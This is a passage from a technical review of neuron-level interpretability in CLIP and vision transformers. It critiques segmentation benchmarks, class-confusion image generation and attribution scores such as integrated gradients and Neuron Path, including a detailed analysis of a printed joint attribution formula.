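To find a dog in an image, they encode the class name and compute its dot product with the direction $r_n$ of every neuron in layers 8 to 10. They take the 200 neurons (out of 9,216) whose dot products have the largest absolute values and average their activations at each patch. They then rescale this map from 0 to 1 and count everything above 0.5 as dog.

This procedure uses the neurons' directions but not their word lists, so it tests whether neurons that write towards "dog" are active where the dog is. A neuron could pass even if its word list were useless. Ranking by absolute value allows for the arbitrary signs of the directions, but it also includes neurons that push away from "dog", and their activity counts in favour of "dog".

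The test and most of the baselines come from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The dataset, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 images from 445 classes, with a mask for the object in each. The simplest baseline, raw attention, shows how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(b)}$ over the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. The method that Chefer and colleagues propose replaces the plain attention with

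$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \underset{h}{\text{mean}}\,\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$

where $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the class score, $R^{(b)}$ is a relevance score, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, going backwards. Partial LRP does this for the last layer only. GradCAM needs a spatial feature map, so Chefer and colleagues gave it the class token's row of the last attention layer.

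The baseline labelled TextSpan is a heatmap from the 2023 paper by Gandelsman and colleagues, but it does not use the TextSpan algorithm. For each patch, the method sums the direct contributions to the class token across all attention heads, then takes the dot product with the text embedding of the class name. It then subtracts the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes to remove constant patterns.

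In the table, mIoU is the mean intersection over union, and mAP is the mean average precision, computed from the map before any threshold is applied. The last column shows whether the map changes for a different class.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP | Depends on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial LRP | 55.0 | 35.5 | 66.9 | barely |
| LRP | 62.9 | 35.8 | 68.5 | barely |
| GradCAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 | yes |
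| Rollout | 61.8 | 42.6 | 74.0 | no |
| Chefer and colleagues | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 | yes |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 | no |
| TextSpan heatmap | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 | yes |
| Neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 | yes |

The neurons score almost 20 points of mIoU higher than GradCAM, but only 0.9 higher than the TextSpan heatmap. The heatmap's own score varies more than that between papers. It was 54.5 in 2023 and 57.1 in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

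Scores for the older heatmaps vary even more. The method of Chefer and colleagues scored 61.95 in its original test on a ViT-B/16 classifier, but 49.1 here on CLIP. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) lists the original figures under the heading "CLIP ViT", and *RefAM* (2025) takes its baseline figures from that paper. A reader of either table could wrongly conclude that a heatmap from 2020 does better on CLIP than the neurons do.

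The small lead over TextSpan may also come mostly from how much of the object each heatmap covers, and have little to do with meaning. Gandelsman and colleagues observe that the TextSpan heatmap highlights distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of it. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) notes that pixel accuracy and mask IoU favour maps with high values across the whole object. A map that highlights only a dog's face scores lower on these measures, even if CLIP relied on the face to classify the image as "dog".

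### What an object mask can test

Raw attention ignores the class name, yet it scores higher than GradCAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues, which both use the class name. DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels or text, is an even clearer case. Helbling and colleagues report that its attention maps reach 69.4 mIoU on the same images. Most of these images show one central object, so a method can do well by finding whatever stands out from the background. Two hundred neurons that respond to any foreground object would produce equally good masks for "dog" and "teapot".

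Three controls would show how much the choice of neurons matters: 200 random neurons from the same layers, the 200 that best match a different class, and the 200 most active on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues report none of them. Without the control using the most active neurons, the experiment can't show that matching directions to a class name works better than the simplest activation baseline.

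Results for the TextSpan heatmap suggest that a good mask does not guarantee a correct meaning. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the heatmap on parts of objects, such as heads, tails and paws. When the part was visible, the heatmap outlined it with an mIoU of 46.2. But the heatmap's total score was no better than guessing (AUC 0.495) at telling ImageNet images with the part from images of the same class without it. CLIP's score for a part depended mostly on the class. It averaged 19.4 when the part was visible, 19.2 when it was missing, and 14.8 on images of another class that never has it.

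Images with several objects are a harder test because the method must also assign the right name to each region. Helbling and colleagues found that the TextSpan heatmap's mIoU fell from 56.2 on single-class PASCAL VOC images to 38.1 on images with several classes. Bu and Gandelsman studied a ResNet-based CLIP on such images and found that neuron maps did much worse than head maps, the opposite of the order in the table above. Their architecture and method also differ from those in the table, but the neurons' narrow lead on single objects may not carry over to images with several.

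*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that comes closer to measuring meaning. It averages the patch features inside the box around an object and checks whether the correct category name is the best match. In a ViT-B/16 CLIP, this succeeds for 11.3% of objects using the final patch tokens and 43.1% using the patches' contributions to the class token in the last attention layer. A similar test for neurons could average 200 maps for each category and check whether the "dog" map is the strongest inside a dog's box.

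Neither test shows whether the region affects the prediction. To test this, Chefer and colleagues blacked out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and measured how fast the classifier's accuracy fell. Averaged over the removal of 10% to 90% of the pixels, accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 34.1% with GradCAM, where lower is better. Gandelsman and colleagues did not run this test on the neuron maps.

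### Stronger segmenters

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the neurons with methods for explaining a network. Methods built for segmentation have since made much more progress, but most were tested on harder datasets, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the neurons' 59.0.

Some methods use CLIP alone. *MARS-CLIP* (Saito, Ito and colleagues, 2026) processes the image both whole and in enlarged pieces, and uses colour and the attention maps of a middle layer to sharpen the outlines. On PASCAL VOC, where each pixel belongs to one of 20 classes or the background, it scores 62.0 mIoU, compared with 18.6 for plain CLIP. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) adjusts CLIP's layers, heads and tokens. TraceCLIP uses the patch contributions described above to decide which patches belong together, and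 scores 1.3 to 4.5 points higher than earlier training-free methods across eight benchmarks.

Methods that add other vision models do better still. *CorrCLIPv2* (2026) reports ten-benchmark averages of 46.6 for ReME, 45.7 for CorrCLIP and 41.0 for Trident, and much lower scores for methods that only modify CLIP's attention.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes CHILI, which reaches 60.2 on ImageNet-Segmentation by giving more weight to the attention heads whose maps best match labelled masks, which the neurons did not need. ConceptAttention reaches 71.0 using the internal vectors of Flux, an image generator, and RefAM reports a higher score still. The neurons are therefore a reasonable but not outstanding way to segment images.

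### Images that contain what a neuron confuses

The second task does use the word lists. The aim is to produce an image of one class, such as a dog, that CLIP mistakes for another, such as a deer, because of other things in the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Compute $v = M_{\text{text}}(\text{deer}) - M_{\text{text}}(\text{dog})$, the direction that moves an image from "dog" towards "deer". Take the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest absolute dot product with $v$.
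2. Score every word $j$ by $w_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j}^{n}\,(v\cdot r_n)$, where $\gamma_j^n$ is the word's coefficient in neuron $n$'s list. Drop synonyms of "deer" and keep the top 25 words.
3. Have a language model, Llama 3, write short image descriptions that mention a dog and as many of these words as possible, but no deer.
4. Have a text-to-image model, DeepFloyd IF, make ten images from each of ten descriptions. Remove by hand any image that shows a deer or lacks a dog.

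Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one neuron has a dot product of 0.3 with $v$ and a coefficient of 0.8 for "moss". Another has a dot product of −0.2 and coefficients of −0.4 for "moss" and 0.9 for "sofa". Then "moss" scores 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 and "sofa" scores −0.18, so the dog goes into a mossy scene and not onto a sofa. Flipping the sign of a neuron's direction flips both its dot product with $v$ and its coefficients, so the arbitrary signs that make some of the printed word lists confusing don't affect the scores.

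The team repeated the process three times for each of five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. CLIP chose between the two classes in each pair. The table shows the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with the standard deviation over the three runs for the main method.

| Shown → mistaken for | Random neurons | Indirect-effect texts | Similar words | Second-order texts |
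|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 (±1.9) |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 (±0.5) |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 (±4.5) |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 (±0.9) |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 (±4.5) |

"Random neurons" repeats the procedure with 100 random neurons, and "indirect-effect texts" uses word lists computed from the neurons' indirect effects. "Similar words" skips the neurons and uses the words whose text vectors are closest to $v$.

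The similar-words baseline is the most informative of the three. CLIP compares images with text, so words that resemble "deer" more than "dog" might make it misclassify an image even if they were chosen without any knowledge of its neurons. For dogs and deer, the neurons' words worked about seven times as often as these similar words, so they evidently contain information about CLIP's mistakes that isn't in the text vectors alone. The random-neuron baseline helps rule out the possibility that CLIP fails only because the images are crowded with odd objects.

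For the other pairs, the success rates are low, between 5 and 8 images in 100. Three runs are also too few to establish some of the differences. For bird and frog, the neurons' 8.0 (±4.5) is not clearly better than the similar words' 5.0 (±2.9). For horse and automobile, the indirect-effect texts varied by ±3.7 around their average of 2.8. The results for dog and deer and for ship and truck are much more consistent.

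The manual filtering is necessary because an image that really contains a deer would wrongly count as a success. But it requires judgment about cases such as a dog with slightly deer-like ears. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many images they removed or whether the person removing them knew which method had produced each one.

A low rate can also come from the tools. Llama 3 may leave out the important words, or the image generator may fail to draw them, so the image lacks the combination meant to fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using the attack to measure interpretability methods, reasoning that better understanding should lead to better attacks. That works for comparing methods that share the same language model and generator, as these four did, but the absolute numbers reflect the tools as much as the neurons.

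For selected successful images, heatmaps showed that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer and the correct object contributed least. This supports the idea that the added concepts cause the mistake, but it doesn't show that they act through the 100 selected neurons. To test that, one could average those neurons' effects on the successful images and see whether CLIP's answer returns to "dog".

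### From many neurons to one

The generated images also test a description's consequences for CLIP's output, which fit metrics such as correlation don't. This test relies on the assumption that the concepts a neuron writes towards also activate it. The assumption fails for the made-up fence neuron, which writes towards big cats. To make CLIP mistake a tabby for a tiger, the procedure might add a lion to the picture, even though the neuron responds to fences. So a failed attack doesn't prove that the output description is wrong.

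A successful attack is weak evidence about any single neuron, because the words come from 100 lists. Segmentation has the same problem. Suppose 60 of the 200 chosen neurons have a value of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the other 140 have a value of 0.3 everywhere. The average is 0.51 on the object and 0.21 off it, so rescaling gives a perfect mask even though 70% of the neurons don't distinguish the object from the background.

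The random-neuron baseline doesn't solve this, because random neurons have little influence on the choice between the two classes, whatever their word lists contain. A more specific control would keep the 100 selected neurons and their dot products with $v$ but shuffle the word lists among them. If the attack still worked nearly as well, the lists would describe the neurons only as a group.

A smaller demonstration by Gandelsman and colleagues depends more on individual neurons' word lists. For a given image, they take the layer 9 neurons whose second-order effect is above the 98th percentile and add up their word coefficients, weighted by the size of the effect. In the examples shown, 29 to 59 neurons qualified, and the top ten words were related to the objects in the image or their surroundings. The highest-ranked word usually came from only one or two neurons' lists, so an error in those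 lists would be visible. But they show only a few images and report no score. Unlike the sum used for the attack, this one also changes if a neuron's direction has the wrong sign.

Researchers can also use described components to find a model's mistakes on ordinary photos. Dreyer and colleagues automatically flagged suspicious components of CLIP's representation, inspected them by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from ambiguous prompts, such as "crane" for the bird or the machine, and others from compound nouns, text in the image or misleading correlations. Their components are sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons, so the result doesn't validate neuron descriptions. Each case still has the advantage of starting from one component and its concept, just as Goh's piggy-bank attack started from the description of a single neuron.

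## Scoring how much a prediction depends on a neuron

In the segmentation test, Gandelsman and colleagues chose neurons whose directions matched a class name, so they used the same 200 neurons for every photo of a dog. To find the neurons a single prediction depends on, we need a score that changes with the image. Wang and colleagues tried four such scores on vision transformers that classify ImageNet photos, none of them CLIP. One score is the neuron's activation, and the other three use gradients in different ways.

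In the formulas below, $a_n$ is neuron $n$'s actual value on the image, $v_n$ is that value treated as a variable, and $F$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

### The largest activation

The activation rule picks one neuron in each layer $l$:

$n_l=\underset{n\,\in\,\text{layer } l}{\arg\max}\; a_n$

It needs only one forward pass, and it assumes that the most active neurons carry the most important information.

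In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses to express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They compared activation with a gradient-based score and tuned both to select about four neurons per fact.

| | Chosen by activation | Chosen by gradients |
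|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| Average value on texts that mention both parts of the fact | 2.47 | 0.49 |
| Average value on random texts | 2.24 | −0.02 |

When neurons were ranked by activation, nearly half of those picked for one fact were also picked for an unrelated one, and they were almost as active on random texts. A neuron whose value is always high will rank near the top for any input. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) also points out that neurons with large values may support competing answers. In an image classifier, the most active neuron on a photo of a tabby could support "tiger".

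### Integrated gradients for one neuron

The gradient-based score in the table is knowledge attribution, which applies integrated gradients to one neuron at a time:

$\mathrm{IG}(n)=a_n\displaystyle\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_n}\right|_{v_n=\alpha a_n} d\alpha$

Averaging the gradient helps when the output stops changing before the neuron reaches its actual value. For example, if $F=\min(1,a)$ and $a=2$, the gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the neuron's value gives zero, even though setting the neuron to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

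Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with an average over 20 equal steps. They keep the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score, then discard those that don't recur in most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. The second filter is meant to remove neurons that respond to the grammar or wording. Photos have no equivalent of reworded prompts, and Wang and colleagues take the five highest-scoring neurons for each image.

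The exact integral has a simple meaning. By the chain rule, $a_n$ times the gradient is the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$, so integrating it from 0 to 1 gives

$\mathrm{IG}(n)=F(v_n=a_n)-F(v_n=0)$

This property is called completeness. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses the same theorem to divide a language model's output probability among its layers. For a single neuron, completeness means that the score equals the drop in the output when we zero the neuron and recompute the later layers, so we could get the same number without gradients by running one forward pass with the neuron at zero.

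A ViT-B has 36,864 neurons, so scoring each one separately in 20 steps takes about 737,000 gradient computations per image. BERT has the same number of neurons, so scoring them this way for a fact with nine prompts would take 6.6 million. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average for such a fact, so they probably scaled all the neurons in a layer together and read off their gradients at once, which takes only 12 × 20 = 240 computations per prompt. If so, each neuron's gradient was computed with the rest of its layer scaled down too, and completeness holds only for the layer as a whole.

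### When either of two neurons is enough

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss neurons that have the same effect on the output. Suppose $F=\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, so single-neuron integrated gradients give each a score of 0, even though zeroing both takes the output to 0.

Scaling both neurons together solves this. The output is then $\min(1,2\alpha)$, and each neuron's gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, then 0. So each neuron gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

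Scoring neurons separately can also count the same effect twice. If $F=ab$ with $a=b=1$, zeroing either neuron takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but zeroing both neurons lowers the output by only 1. Joint scaling again gives each neuron 0.5.

Overlap of this kind could be common in vision transformers because later components can compensate for a missing one. Such overlap is a good reason to score neurons as a set. But we can't use a share of 0.5 to predict what happens when we remove one neuron, since doing so changes nothing in the first example and eliminates the output in the second.

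### Opposite depths in ViT and MAE

To motivate their own method, Wang and colleagues ran single-neuron knowledge attribution on two models that each have 12 layers of the same width and use the same patch size. ViT-B-16 learned from labelled images, while MAE-B-16, a masked autoencoder, first learned to fill in hidden patches of images and then to classify whole images. The team counted how many of each image's top five neurons were in each layer, and the distributions across layers were almost opposite in the two models.

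They take this as a sign that single-neuron scores miss part of how the models work. In their view, every layer should have at least one significant neuron, because visual information builds up from simple patterns to concepts as it passes through the layers. They compare this to human vision, where the pathway between the retina and the visual cortex matters as much as the retina and cortex themselves.

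The scores could still be right despite this finding, because the models had different pretraining and their predictions may depend on neurons at different depths. Redundancy could also explain the finding. If one model spreads a function over many similar neurons in its late layers, each neuron will get a low score on its own even if the layer is essential. Zeroing whole layers in both models would help distinguish these possibilities.

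A method that must choose one neuron per layer can't settle the question either, because it will select the same number of neurons at every depth in any model.

### Influence patterns

One way to connect neurons in different layers is to measure how strongly each one affects the next. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, multiply the gradients along a sequence of nodes $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ that starts at an input word and ends at the output of interest:

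$\mathcal I=\displaystyle\int_0^1\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \pi_t}{\partial \pi_{t-1}}\,d\alpha$

Here $\alpha$ moves the whole input from an uninformative starting point to its actual value. If the gradient of the second node with respect to the first is 0.5, and the gradient of the output with respect to the second node is 0.4, their product is 0.2. By the chain rule, this product covers every route through the network that passes through the chosen nodes.

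The search begins with only the input word and the output. At each layer, it adds the node that gives the sequence the greatest influence. Lu and colleagues used word vectors, attention heads and skip connections as nodes, not MLP neurons. Skip connections copy a token's vector from one layer to the next and make up the residual stream. About 75% of the nodes in their detailed patterns were skip connections, so much of the influence reached the output without passing through an attention head at every layer.

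Wang and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for vision transformers. Their nodes are MLP neurons, and $\alpha$ scales the image from all zeros to its actual pixels. In their formula, the product ends at the neuron in the last layer and omits that neuron's effect on the class. Lu and colleagues end the product at a quantity such as the score for "is" minus the score for "are", so their search favours nodes that matter for that choice. Without this last factor, the search would find a chain of neurons that strongly affect one another, whether or not they affect the prediction. If Wang and colleagues ran the formula as printed, their baseline is weaker than the original method.

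### Neuron Path's joint score and search

Neuron Path, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, takes one neuron from each layer and scales the values of all of them from zero to their actual levels together. For $N$ neurons, ordinary joint integrated gradients would be

$\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, g_n,\qquad g_n=\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_n}\right|_{(\alpha a_1,\dots,\alpha a_N)}d\alpha$

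so $g_n$ is neuron $n$'s average gradient while the whole set grows. This sum is complete. It equals the drop in the output when we zero all $N$ neurons.

ViT-B has about $7\times10^{41}$ possible paths with one neuron per layer, far too many to try. Neuron Path searches greedily instead:

1. Score every neuron in the first layer and keep the best one.
2. In the next layer, score each neuron together with those already chosen, and add the one that gives the highest joint score.
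3. Repeat until the path has a neuron from every layer.

This needs only 36,864 joint scores, but it gives up part of the benefit of joint scoring. The first choice uses single-neuron scores, because the path is still empty. Suppose that either $a$ in layer 1 or $b$ in layer 2 is enough to keep the output high, and that another neuron in layer 1, $c$, adds 0.01. Then $a$ scores 0, so the search picks $c$. When the search reaches layer 2, $a$ is still active and keeps the output high without $b$, so $b$ adds nothing to the score, and the search misses the pair that the prediction depends on most.

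The joint score also differs from a measure of flow along a path, because it sets each chosen neuron to a given fraction of its actual value. A change in the chosen layer 3 neuron therefore can't reach the output by altering the chosen layer 4 neuron, which is the effect an influence pattern measures. If two neurons contribute separately and don't influence each other, an influence pattern through both neurons scores zero, while the joint score counts both contributions. Neuron Path therefore finds a set of neurons, one per layer, and "path" is a loose name for it.

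At 20 steps each, the 36,864 joint scores again require about 737,000 gradient computations per image. Wang and colleagues report that an experiment on ImageNet's validation images took 10 to 20 hours on A40 GPUs. Processing all 50,000 images within 20 hours using the method as written would require over 500,000 gradient computations per second, which is not realistic. They mention computing the integrated gradients in parallel, and the running time suggests that they scored all the candidates in a layer from the same 20 gradient computations. If they did this by scaling the whole layer at once, they selected neurons using a somewhat different score from the one in the paper.

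The definition also doesn't specify which token's neuron value to use. Dai and colleagues use only the value at the position of the missing word, where BERT predicts the answer. The closest equivalent in a vision transformer is the class token, but a score computed there would leave out the neuron's effects through the image patches. Scaling the neuron at every token would include them. The activation rule doesn't specify the token either.

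### The formula as printed

The joint attribution score that Wang and colleagues define is not the ordinary joint version of integrated gradients. They print

$\mathrm{JAS}=\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_l}\,d\alpha$

with the gradients taken while all $N$ values grow together. The inner sum runs over all the gradients and is the same for every $n$, so the formula simplifies to

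$\mathrm{JAS}=\Big(\displaystyle\sum_n a_n\Big)\Big(\sum_l g_l\Big)$

The printed formula multiplies each neuron's activation by every neuron's gradient, including its own. This is ordinary integrated gradients when there is one neuron, but with more neurons the score may not equal the change in the output. For example, if $F=0.3a+0.1b$ with $a=2$ and $b=1$, the ordinary joint score is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, which is the true change when both neurons go to zero. The printed formula gives (2 + 1) × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.2.

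The table compares the rules on three made-up cases, with $a$ in an earlier layer than $b$. The influence pattern runs from $a$ through $b$ to the output.

| Case | True change | Single-neuron scores of a, b | Ordinary joint shares of a, b | Influence pattern | Printed joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: F = min(1, a + b), a = b = 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate effects: F = 0.3a + 0.1b, a = 2, b = 1 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
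| Chain: b copies a, F = b, a = 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |

If all the neurons in a set have the same value, the printed score is $N$ times the true change. This error matters mainly because it can change which neurons the search selects. Suppose the path so far consists of one neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, for a score of 0.6. Adding a neuron with a value of 5 and a gradient of zero raises the printed score to 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, although the new neuron has no effect on the output. A sufficiently active neuron could raise the score even if it slightly lowers the probability of the correct class.

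The opposite mistake is possible too. Let $A$ be the sum of the activations already on the path and $G$ the sum of their gradients. If adding a neuron with value $a$ and gradient $g$ leaves the other gradients unchanged, the score rises by

$A\,g+G\,a+a\,g$

Only the last term is the new neuron's own effect. A large gradient raises the first term even when the neuron's value is close to zero, and a large value raises the second even when the gradient is close to zero. Suppose $A=6$ and $G=0.05$. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.02 contributes 0.04 to the output and brings the score to 8 × 0.07 = 0.56. A neuron with a value of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.08 contributes 0.0008 but brings the score to 6.01 × 0.13 = 0.78, so the search picks the second neuron even though zeroing or doubling it would barely change the prediction.

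The printed formula could be a notation error, with the experiments using the ordinary version. The published scores are evidence against that, at least if $F$ is a probability, as the paper defines it. For ViT-L-32, a larger model with 24 layers, Neuron Path's score is 1.0086. Zeroing neurons can't lower a probability by more than 1, and here it lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. For MAE-B-16, the score is 0.0095, although zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. A 20-step approximation has some error, but probably not enough to explain both scores. The printed formula could produce scores like these, and so could a version that uses the model's raw class scores instead of probabilities.

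Whichever formula Wang and colleagues used, readers shouldn't treat the scores as the amount a path contributes to a prediction. The neurons may still be well chosen, and zeroing or doubling them tests this without relying on the scores.

### Better gradients and learned scores

Work on language models suggests that ordinary integrated gradients aren't the best way to rank neurons either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a method called RelP on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". RelP simplifies the network before computing gradients by fixing the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and one factor of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values for the given input. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals,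 so that they share the credit. A neuron's score is the simplified gradient multiplied by the change in the neuron's value between two versions of the sentence.

Each ranking was tested by keeping its highest-scoring neurons and replacing all the others with their averages. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Neurons are counted separately at each word, so the same channel can count more than once.

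The choice of unit also made a large difference. With integrated gradients, sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of entries from the MLP's output vector. This is a reason for caution about studies that look for important "neurons" among the output entries of a vision transformer's layers.

Like the second-order formula for CLIP, RelP holds the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, so it would also miss a neuron that matters because it changes where later layers attend. The results suggest that for verb agreement the benefit of less noisy gradients outweighs this omission, but that might not be true for a vision transformer.

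Another approach, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns the ranking by training. Every component has a score that starts at zero. Each training step draws a random number $k$ and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a low weight is moved towards the value it would have on an input that calls for a different answer. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, the single resulting ranking should work for both small and large sets of components.

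They tested the method on several language tasks and several kinds of component, including individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The first measure was how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their values. The learned ranking beat integrated gradients on this measure for every kind of component, but the measure gives most of its weight to large sets. On a second measure, which favors small sets that preserve the answer, the learned ranking was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. Drawing small values of $k$ more often put it ahead, but made it do somewhat worse on the first measure. Training therefore gives a modest advantage for finding a dozen important neurons.

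The two approaches are also closely related because, on average, one step of training by plain gradient descent gives a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores account for how components work together. Training takes 5,000 steps and produces one ranking for a whole task, so it can't directly replace a method that ranks neurons for each photo.

*Matryoshka Attribution* also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that any complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a small change in the input. Correcting the sum in the joint attribution score would make the total meaningful, but the individual shares would still need testing.

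*From Heads to Neurons* scores neurons without using gradients. It first identifies the attention heads that matter for a task in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. For each neuron, it computes how much the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream changes the probability of the answer. It then intervenes on the important heads and measures how far this contribution falls, averaging over examples and heads and giving more important heads more weight. A neuron ranks highly if it supports the answer using information from those heads. The number of interventions depends on the number of selected heads, not the number of neurons, so the method takes much less compute than removing neurons one at a time. However, it measures each neuron only at the last token of the input, and it will miss neurons that matter for reasons unrelated to the chosen heads.

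## Does gradient-based selection beat choosing the most active neurons?

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question on vision transformers. Their method, Neuron Path, picked neurons that affected accuracy far more than the most active neurons did. But Neuron Path uses each photo's correct label as well as gradients, and choosing the most active neurons uses neither, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from gradients and how much from the label.

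### Zeroing or doubling one neuron per layer

The test covers four ImageNet classifiers: ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32, the larger ViT-L-32, and the masked autoencoder MAE-B-16. The last number in each name is the patch width in pixels. For each of the 50,000 validation images, each method selects one neuron per layer, for a total of 12 neurons, or 24 in ViT-L-32. Wang and colleagues set those neurons to zero, recomputed the prediction and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this with the neurons' values doubled instead. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

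| Model | Change | Most active neurons | Influence pattern | Neuron Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | zeroed | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-16 | doubled | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | zeroed | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-B-32 | doubled | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | zeroed | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| ViT-L-32 | doubled | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | zeroed | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
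| MAE-B-16 | doubled | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

The methods rank in the same order in all eight rows. On ViT-B-16, zeroing the 12 neurons that Neuron Path selected, out of 36,864, reduced the number of correct answers by a net 1,200, while zeroing the most active neurons increased it by 35. The small effect of the most active neurons on the first three models is more surprising because zeroing them removes the largest values.

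Neuron Path also produced the largest increases and decreases in the probability of the correct class. Wang and colleagues measure these as relative changes, which can make small effects look large. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the relative change is +200%, but the model's answer is almost certainly still wrong. They use the median as well as the mean, which reduces this problem.

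The third measure is the joint attribution score. On ViT-B-16, Neuron Path scores 0.41, compared with 0.04 for influence patterns and about zero for choosing the most active neurons. This result isn't independent evidence, because Neuron Path searches for the neurons with the highest joint score. The score also isn't a change in probability, since it reached 1.0086 on ViT-L-32 and a probability can't change by more than 1. The evidence for Neuron Path therefore comes from the zeroing and doubling tests.

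### The advantage of knowing the label

Neuron Path scores neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct class. If the model mistakes a tabby for a tiger, the method selects neurons that support "tabby", and doubling their activations sometimes corrects the mistake.

Suppose every layer has two neurons with equally large effects on the model's output for an image, one supporting the correct class and the other a competing class. A rule that uses the label can always pick the first, while a rule that doesn't might pick each neuron half the time. The second rule's average effect on accuracy could then be close to zero, even though every neuron it picks has a large effect on the output.

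This probably isn't the whole explanation for the activation results. A classifier that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix, so large disturbances in random directions should lower its accuracy. Zeroing the neurons barely changed accuracy on the first three models, which suggests that most of those neurons had little effect. Counting every answer that changed, in either direction, would settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only the net change.

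It is reasonable to tell an explanation method which output to explain, and the activation rule's inability to use this information is a weakness. But someone explaining a prediction would normally choose the class the model predicted, which may not be the correct one. Because the neurons are selected using the correct label, doubling them is also not a way to improve a classifier, which has to work without knowing that label.

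The influence-pattern results are harder to interpret. If Wang and colleagues ran this baseline as printed, without the class, its lead over activation shows that gradients help even without the label. But doubling 12 neurons would then have raised MAE-B-16's accuracy by 4.15 points without using the correct labels, which would be a remarkably easy way to improve a trained classifier. Perhaps the code ended each path at the correct class's output, in which case both of the methods that beat activation used the label.

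### Missing baselines

The comparison left out random neurons, activation times gradient, and single-neuron integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues used single-neuron integrated gradients only in their preliminary study of which layers contain important neurons.

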